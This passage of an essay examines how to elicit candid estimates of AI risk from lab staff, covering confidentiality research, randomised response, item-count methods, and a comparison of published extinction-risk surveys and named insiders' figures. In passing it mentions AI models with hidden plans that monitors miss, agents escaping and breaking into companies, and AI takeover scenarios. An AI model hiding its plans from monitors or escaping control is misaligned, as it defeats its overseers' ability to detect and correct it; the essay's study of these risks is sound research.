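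Too much reassurance about confidentiality can backfire. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, examined how data-protection promises affect people's willingness to take part in surveys. In 1992 the same researchers reported that people who received an elaborate assurance were less willing to take part than people who received a short one or none. The elaborate assurance also led them to expect more threatening questions, perhaps because it made them wonder why their answers needed so much protection.

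Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, tested whether the details of the risk affect people's willingness to take part in a survey. They described hypothetical surveys to some people and sent a real one to others. Telling people how likely they were to be identified made little difference, but spelling out the harm that could follow made them less willing.

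The sample promise for the imaginary workshop on monitoring is about 300 words long and mentions courts, reporting duties and deaths. On this evidence, it may scare off some guests. I would still keep the exceptions, because lab staff who come to discuss hidden plans in AI models already expect a sensitive conversation. The organiser could open the invitation with two plain sentences and put the full promise underneath.

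### Hiding the answer from the organiser

If promises of confidentiality have only a modest effect, the organiser can use a method that makes each answer ambiguous, such as randomised response, in which a card or another random device tells some people what to say. In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed 35 years of research on it. In six studies the researchers already knew each person's true answer. On average, 38% of answers were false with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods. In another 32 studies the researchers didn't know the true answers, but randomised response generally produced more admissions, and the difference was larger for more sensitive subjects.

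This is a real improvement, though more than a third of people still gave a false answer. The increase in admissions is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because admissions of a rare behaviour will rise if the instructions confuse some people into answering at random.

Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) found signs that respondents in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults were unable or unwilling to use randomised response properly. They question whether the technique has ever worked as intended. AI engineers would understand the instructions better than the average adult, but they might still be unwilling to follow an instruction to say "yes, my employer's safeguard fails".

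A study of a real vote further supports randomised response. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an amendment that would have defined a fertilised egg as a person. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro later asked voters how they had voted, using direct questions and several indirect methods, and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions substantially understated the "no" vote, which was awkward to admit in a conservative state. Randomised response came much closer. This result is among the more relevant to AI because it concerns a controversial opinion and the researchers could check the total.

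In the **item count technique**, half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second averages 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Holbrook and Krosnick's *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* found that this method lowered reported turnout in a telephone survey. It made no clear difference in internet surveys, perhaps because people already feel freer to be honest when nobody is listening.

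Anonymity does not always remove the urge to give an acceptable answer. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson used a version of the item count technique with people who were already answering anonymously and in private. Compared with direct questions, it raised the share who reported a non-heterosexual identity by about 65% and the share who disapproved of having an openly gay manager by about 67%. When asked directly, then, people concealed facts and opinions that would embarrass them in front of quite different audiences. In an anonymous survey about AI, some respondents may similarly play down their fear while others play down their scepticism.

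### When anonymity makes people careless

In 2012 Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported three studies in which college students answered questions either completely anonymously or in a way that could be linked to them. Anonymity sometimes led them to report more embarrassing things about themselves. But it consistently made their reports less accurate and increased "satisficing", which means giving the first acceptable answer instead of thinking about the question.

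The students had much less to fear than an engineer who criticises her employer, so the loss of care may have outweighed a small gain in honesty. For the engineer, the gain in honesty could outweigh the loss of care. Still, the finding should worry anyone who collects probabilities on an anonymous web form. A respondent who wants to finish the survey can type "10%" without thinking about the question, and nobody will ask her to explain her answer.

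People can be more accurate when they expect their answers to be checked. Hanmer, Banks and White told some respondents in a national survey that their answers about voting would be checked against public records, and fewer of those respondents falsely claimed to have voted. An organiser can't check a private fear against a public record, but she can ask for forecasts of safety-test scores, as with Cooke's method, and later post each person's accuracy under a random code. Participants would know that their errors would be published, but nobody else would know whose they were.

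In a 1999 research review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's views to others, improves thinking only under some conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy, asks about their reasoning and has not revealed its own views. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift their own views towards it. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it.

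There is a good argument for confidential interviews over anonymous forms, at least when the interviewer is competent. An engineer who must explain her estimate to a knowledgeable stranger has a reason to think it through, and the promise of confidentiality still protects her from her employer. The interviewer has to keep her own opinion of AI risk to herself. A workshop chair who plans to read out written reasons without names should tell guests before they write them.

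### Frank answers that are wrong

A candid answer matches what a person believes, and an accurate answer matches the world. Suppose a developer's monitor misses 30 out of every 100 hidden plans. An engineer who has seen some spectacular failures believes it misses 50, but says 35 because her manager will read the answer. Her error has two parts:

> stated answer − truth = (belief − truth) + (stated answer − belief)
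>
> 35 − 30 = (50 − 30) + (35 − 50)

Confidentiality affects the second bracket. If it works perfectly, she says 50, which is franker than 35 but much further from the true value of 30. If she had believed 30 and said 15 to please her manager, confidentiality would have made her answer both franker and more accurate.

Evidence and careful thought affect how accurate people's beliefs are, rather than how candidly they report them. On the most favourable reading of the Fed's experience, publication made newcomers' beliefs more accurate but made newcomers less candid. Confidentiality could do the opposite to lab staff, by letting them say what they think while giving them less reason to check whether it is true.

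Somebody can eventually measure a monitor's true failure rate and see which effect was larger, but nobody can do that for the probability that AI kills everyone. If a confidential survey produces higher estimates than a public one, that may show people were holding back, but it doesn't show that the higher figure is closer to the real risk. Organisers often treat the more alarming private number as the true one, but none of these experiments justifies that.

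### Whether the findings apply to AI insiders

The candour effect depends on people believing the promise. Before 1993, the Fed's members had no doubts about privacy because they didn't know the transcripts existed. A lab employee in 2026 has read about colleagues who had to unlock their phones and private documents that became court exhibits. She may treat a confidential interview as if it were public, in which case the promise will change little. If she trusts the organiser, the effect could be larger than at the Fed, where governors serve terms of up to fourteen years and dissenting votes are normal.

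The effect of confidentiality also depends on which audience the speaker is worried about. Greenspan heard everything members said both before and after 1993, so we can't tell from the Fed's experience how frank they would have been without him, or how much a promise of confidentiality would help an engineer whose manager is at the table.

Confidentiality may raise some people's risk estimates and lower others'. Academics who fear sounding like cranks may hide high estimates, while guests at a meeting full of worried safety researchers may hide low ones. If both groups became more candid, the estimates would spread out, but the average might hardly move. An organiser who compared only the averages could then wrongly conclude that the promise of confidentiality had no effect.

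Most of the survey experiments concern things people know about themselves, such as whether they voted. An engineer also knows whether she saw a test fail, so those findings probably apply to her account of it. But she may not have a probability of catastrophe in mind until somebody asks, and her answer may depend more on the wording of the question, or on the last figure she heard, than on who will read it. Some insiders now give alarming probabilities under their own names, which suggests they have less to gain from confidentiality on that subject than on their employer's unpublished test results.

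The little direct evidence from the AI field is anecdotal. In an online discussion of a survey of AI risk researchers, one participant recalled answering a different survey in August 2020. He felt uneasy giving his real probabilities because he was putting 65% on things he expected reputable colleagues to put at only 10%. He gave them anyway. He thought the survey was anonymous but was not certain.

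He had also noticed, after two conversations with people he expected to dislike high numbers, that his stated probability of transformative AI within ten years seemed unusually low for him, though he had not lowered it on purpose. He had been worried about the listener, so a promise of confidentiality from that listener might not have helped. But this is one man's recollection of two ordinary conversations, and he acknowledged that estimates vary from one occasion to the next. Another participant objected that earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than the survey under discussion, so anonymity alone could not explain its high figures.

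#### What a proper test would need

A direct experiment is possible but would need many participants. Suppose 43% of lab employees would say under their own names that their company's monitoring is unreliable, and 53% would say so in confidence. A researcher would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. If the figures were 40% and 60%, she would need about 95 in each. Samples as small as the 25 researchers in the interview study by Field and colleagues, or the 20 guests at the imaginary workshop, could reveal only a very large effect.

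The researcher would also have to decide when to tell people whether they will be named. If she tells them in the invitation, more people may refuse in the named group, and she can't tell whether the groups' answers differ because of candour or because of who agreed to take part. If she first asks everyone to accept either condition, the two groups will be comparable, but the most frightened employees, for whom confidentiality probably matters most, will decline at the start.

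An item count experiment would be safer because nobody has to answer under their own name. The researcher could ask one random group of lab staff directly, on an anonymous form, whether their company's monitoring is unreliable, and give the two list versions to two other groups. If the lists produced a higher figure, that would suggest staff hold back even when the form is anonymous. She should also include a forecast that can soon be checked against events, to learn whether the opinions people conceal are accurate.

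## Comparing the results with on-record expert elicitation

Nobody seems to have tested whether lab staff speak more candidly off the record, so people look for this effect by comparing figures from different exercises. AI safety leaders invited to a closed summit gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 10% in a broad survey of AI researchers. This gap is weak evidence that experts admit to more fear in private, because published figures range from 0.12% to about 50%, and most of that spread probably comes from who answered.

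Few of the figures appear under an expert's name, because most come from confidential surveys.

### The figures

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In October 2023, the median answer from 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

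AI Impacts ran its latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

The median doubled although the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can push the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the overall median would have been below 10%.

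In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in work on extinction-level risks, surveyed attendees before the event. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5%, the same figure the median researcher gave in 2023, to 95%.

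The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) deliberately recruited people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics" spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

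In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers without asking for any probabilities. When they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

Some insiders have given a number under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk above 10%. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously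 high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Terms | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,321 published researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Unattributed | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts: published researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | The same | Unattributed | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
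| FRI: 11 concerned experts | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Reported by group | Median 20% |
| FRI: 11 sceptics | April–May 2023 | The same | Reported by group | Median 0.12% |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Unattributed, published with consent | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| UCL: 3,718 researchers who answered this question | June–July 2024 | Their single greatest worry about AI | Unattributed | 3% named existential risk |
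| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Named | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction from AI | Named | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | Named | About 50% |

The several estimates of 10% in the table are not necessarily independent, because researchers read one another's estimates and 10% is a convenient number for "unlikely but frightening". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI language models the AI Impacts question and got the same answer. The models have no job to protect and no private knowledge of a lab's plans, and they have probably learned what people in the field usually say.

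### Taking the widest gap apart

The summit's median is about 200 times the FRI sceptics' median. The two groups contained different kinds of people, who answered different questions on different terms, nearly three years apart. Any difference in candour could be at most one of several causes of the gap.

#### Selection

Rosenberg and colleagues' study shows that selecting different participants can be enough to produce a large difference in estimates. Both of its groups answered the same question in the same weeks, yet the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. Wording, date and confidentiality therefore need to explain only the remaining difference between 20% and 25%, and the concerned group had started the project at 25%. Something else could have cancelled out a larger candour effect, but nothing in the figures points to such an effect.

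The concerned experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. Their 20% therefore doesn't represent the view of experts in general. The sceptics were also an unusual group. In an earlier FRI tournament, the middle 90% of experts' and superforecasters' non-zero estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%. When opinions vary that much, an organiser can get almost any median by choosing whom to invite.

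People with no inside knowledge can give higher figures than any of these panels. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed attendees at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question very close to the AI Impacts one. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap between their answers and those of AI researchers mainly to self-selection and differences in population, wording, answer format and date.

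Experts' judgements also vary with job type. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also belonged to. But a closed workshop on AI risk will usually attract a far larger share of safety researchers than a survey of conference authors, which would raise its average risk estimate even if participants were equally candid in both.

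#### Wording

The summit's question did not mention AI. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. That answer raises the summit's median but would not count in FRI's study, which covered only catastrophes caused by AI.

The term "disempowerment" caused more trouble because attendees could mean different things by it. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. These two people could report very different probabilities even if they expected much the same future.

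A single person's views can also produce different headlines. In the public discussion of the summit survey, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover had about a one-in-four chance of causing literal human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover, so a newspaper could accurately report his view as 35% or 9%.

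For the same reason, readers should be careful with the comparison in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) between Hubinger's figure and one from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The typical respondent in 2022 gave a 10% chance of humanity losing control of advanced AI and suffering extinction or something similarly severe. Hubinger was talking about every human dying within ten years, a much narrower event, which makes the same probability much more alarming.

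At the other extreme, a low threshold makes catastrophe seem likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Financial losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina caused more damage than that. In spring 2026, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people (Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article). That threshold is clearer because deaths can be counted.

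Wording had a large effect on answers in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year difference.

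#### Date and confidentiality

AI systems improved greatly between the FRI study in spring 2023 and the summit in February 2026, which may have raised some people's estimates. Opinion may have moved again since. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts respondents said a slower pace of development would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so support for slowing down may have risen less than it seems, but the escaped agents and public warnings of summer and autumn 2026 make some increase likely.

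Confidentiality explains the least about the difference between the summit's answers and the sceptics', because neither group's answers are published under individual names. Without a named group for comparison, the summit's results can't show whether people answer more cautiously when they are identified. The summit's figures also exclude anyone who did not consent to publication. If the most guarded attendees withheld consent, a survey meant to show what leaders privately think lost some of the people whose private opinions differ most from their public ones.

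### The dispute over the summit's guest list

Soon after the organisers published the results, a critic objected that they had selected guests who largely shared the outlook of a few connected AI safety offices, given them memos by some of the most prominent people in that circle, polled them, and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about extinction-level risk and AI safety.

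One of the organisers accepted part of this. He thought it fair to say that the guests, at an event focused on existential risk, leaned towards one set of views, and the published report already included a warning that the sample probably skewed towards worried people. He disagreed about the memos. The organisers had highlighted some at first, but attendees' votes soon determined which were prominent. He thought many people had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he did not have complete data. In his view, the survey showed that leaders disagree widely.

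Another commenter replied that this missed the point, because several other groups also worry about existential risk and their views differ from those of the offices the critic had named. These groups include campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five groups this commenter listed had decent representation at the summit.

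The critic is right about selection, which matters most for the 25% median. His complaint about the memos is unproven and bears more on another result, that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for work on AI-enabled takeovers by people, such as a dictator using AI to stay in power permanently. The memos he had in mind urged more of this work. The organisers could partly settle the matter by comparing answers given before the memos appeared with those given afterwards. Organisers of closed meetings can prevent such disputes by collecting the first answers before sending out any reading, and by publishing how many people of each persuasion they invited.

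### Whether researchers worry about extinction at all

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys more fundamentally. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. When their own open question let people name any worry, the most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

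The two surveys contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending human control of the future and still worry most about fake videos, which she sees every day. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. In the 2024 round, 83% said false information such as deepfakes warranted substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

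The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about existential risk as such. Even so, nearly nine in ten researchers gave answers outside all of these categories.

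Their criticism is most persuasive about precision. Someone who has never thought about the probability of extinction can still type "10", and the survey will include that answer alongside a figure that someone else spent months working out. Katja Grace, the director of AI Impacts, replied to critics of the survey series in the organization's *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. In 2023 her team compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. This is reassuring about characteristics the team could observe beforehand, such as where people work, but nobody can observe how worried people are before they answer.

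The UCL survey had a lower response rate (7.6%) and acknowledges that its respondents also selected themselves. It concludes that the researchers closest to the technology are less certain about it than public debate suggests. But 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and closeness to AI research in general is different from closeness to an unreleased frontier model. AI Impacts says its survey probably also under-represents frontier company researchers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the email addresses. Neither survey can show what most lab insiders think, in public or in private.

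### Whether insiders speak only in private

Insiders voice some of their fears on the record. Hubinger, Nanda and Irving gave their estimates under their own names, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts within days of Coxon's resignation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises statements that month from the heads of the largest labs as saying that the pace of improvement was too fast and that no lab could slow down alone.

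The named estimates are also at least as high as the AI Impacts median, whereas we would expect them to be lower if publicity made everyone understate the risk. But selection could also explain this. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, and according to its FAQ, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. An employee who puts the risk at 1%, or who puts it at 40% but is afraid to say so, had little reason to agree to an on-camera interview.

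Some critics suspect that publicity pushes estimates up. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, said in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that arguments about AI wiping out humanity are "sci-fi" and tempt the labs because they help with recruiting. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible". All three spoke under their own names, so on-record statements also include doubts about doom and about the people who predict it.

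Coxon's more specific claim is that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press. Testing it requires comparing what the same people say to the press and in private, so that differences between the groups sampled can't explain the result. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton spoke both during a closed congressional briefing in September 2026 and after it. But he left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI publicly ever since, so his remarks that day could reveal little about people whose salaries still depend on a lab.

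Insiders therefore do voice general fears on the record, but the claim that they speak only in private may still be true of specifics. For example, hardly any of the named speakers described a failed test of an unreleased model, which is what contracts and trade-secret law most clearly forbid disclosing.

### The missing experiment

A researcher could rule out the other explanations with the randomised comparison described earlier, in which half of the participating lab staff answer under their names and half anonymously. Everyone would answer the same question in the same week, so only the anonymity would differ.

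She should decide beforehand what counts as a high risk, for example at least a 10% chance that AI kills most people by 2050. Suppose 30% of staff would report a high risk under their names and 50% would do so anonymously. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, she needs this many people in each group:

> n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.40 × 0.60) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² / (0.50 − 0.30)² ≈ 93

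The 0.40 is the average of the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. She would need many more people to detect a smaller effect, about 356 in each group if the share rose only from 30% to 40%.

Only about one in ten people invited to take the AI Impacts survey answered it. At that rate, the researcher would have to invite about 1,860 people to get 186 responses. Jasmine Wang guessed that the nearly 1,400 people who signed the July 2026 letter were 8 to 10% of frontier lab staff, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,500. If so, the researcher would have to contact more than a tenth of all frontier lab staff, or about half to detect the smaller effect, and the developers would certainly notice.

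Some people will withdraw when they learn that the researcher will publish their names. She should report how many withdrew from each group and include them in the analysis. If a company forbade its staff to give named answers, the on-record group would have no participants from that company.

A version with academics would be much easier to run. AI Impacts already uses three versions of its extinction question, and it could also randomise what it tells respondents about attribution. Splitting 1,580 respondents into two equal groups would let it detect a difference of about seven percentage points. The result would mostly concern university researchers, but they too have reputations to protect, and some of those Field and his colleagues interviewed described ridicule for raising the subject. If a sample that large showed no effect, organisers should stop presenting the gap between workshop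 and survey results as evidence of hidden fear.

### Which method suits which use

A confidential panel with published questions works best for forecasts that can be scored later. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts about specific events and measures their accuracy over time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance in 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them. If mathematicians confirm it, FRI will know which experts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly compared a year's forecasts with what happened.

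Publishing the question wording also lets outsiders challenge how the organisers describe the results, which they could not do for a workshop that keeps no record. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader compared this with the question the experts had answered and argued that FRI had misdescribed the result.

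Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* breaks large dangers into events that people can check, such as whether more of the world's largest democracies slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Scored questions are less useful for estimating the probability of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between their two groups' estimates, and one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of it.

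Facts known only to insiders call for confidential interviews, with the checks that make unnamed testimony credible. If only four people know whether a particular monitor failed in March, a survey of 1,580 researchers would not help establish it, because averaging would hide those four answers among 1,576 from people who don't know.

People explain their reasons best in long conversations, which need to be confidential only when the reasons involve an employer. In the FRI study, hardly anyone changed sides, but each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, and the exercise showed where they disagreed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned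 experts noted that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. A reader learns more from these differences than from the groups' risk estimates of 20% and 0.12%. People can also explain their reasons in named interviews like Palisade's, where viewers can judge the speaker for themselves.

Early warning requires speed, which rules out most large surveys. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest results, and in that time AI agents broke into real companies. A short, confidential, identically worded poll of the same lab employees every month could pick up a sudden change in their mood within weeks. The organiser would need to watch for changes in who responds, and to publish carefully enough that nobody can work out one person's answer from two successive averages. But a poll can't show what has gone wrong. An employee who has seen a specific danger should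 take it to someone who can investigate or stop it, under whatever legal protection she has, rather than wait for the next poll.
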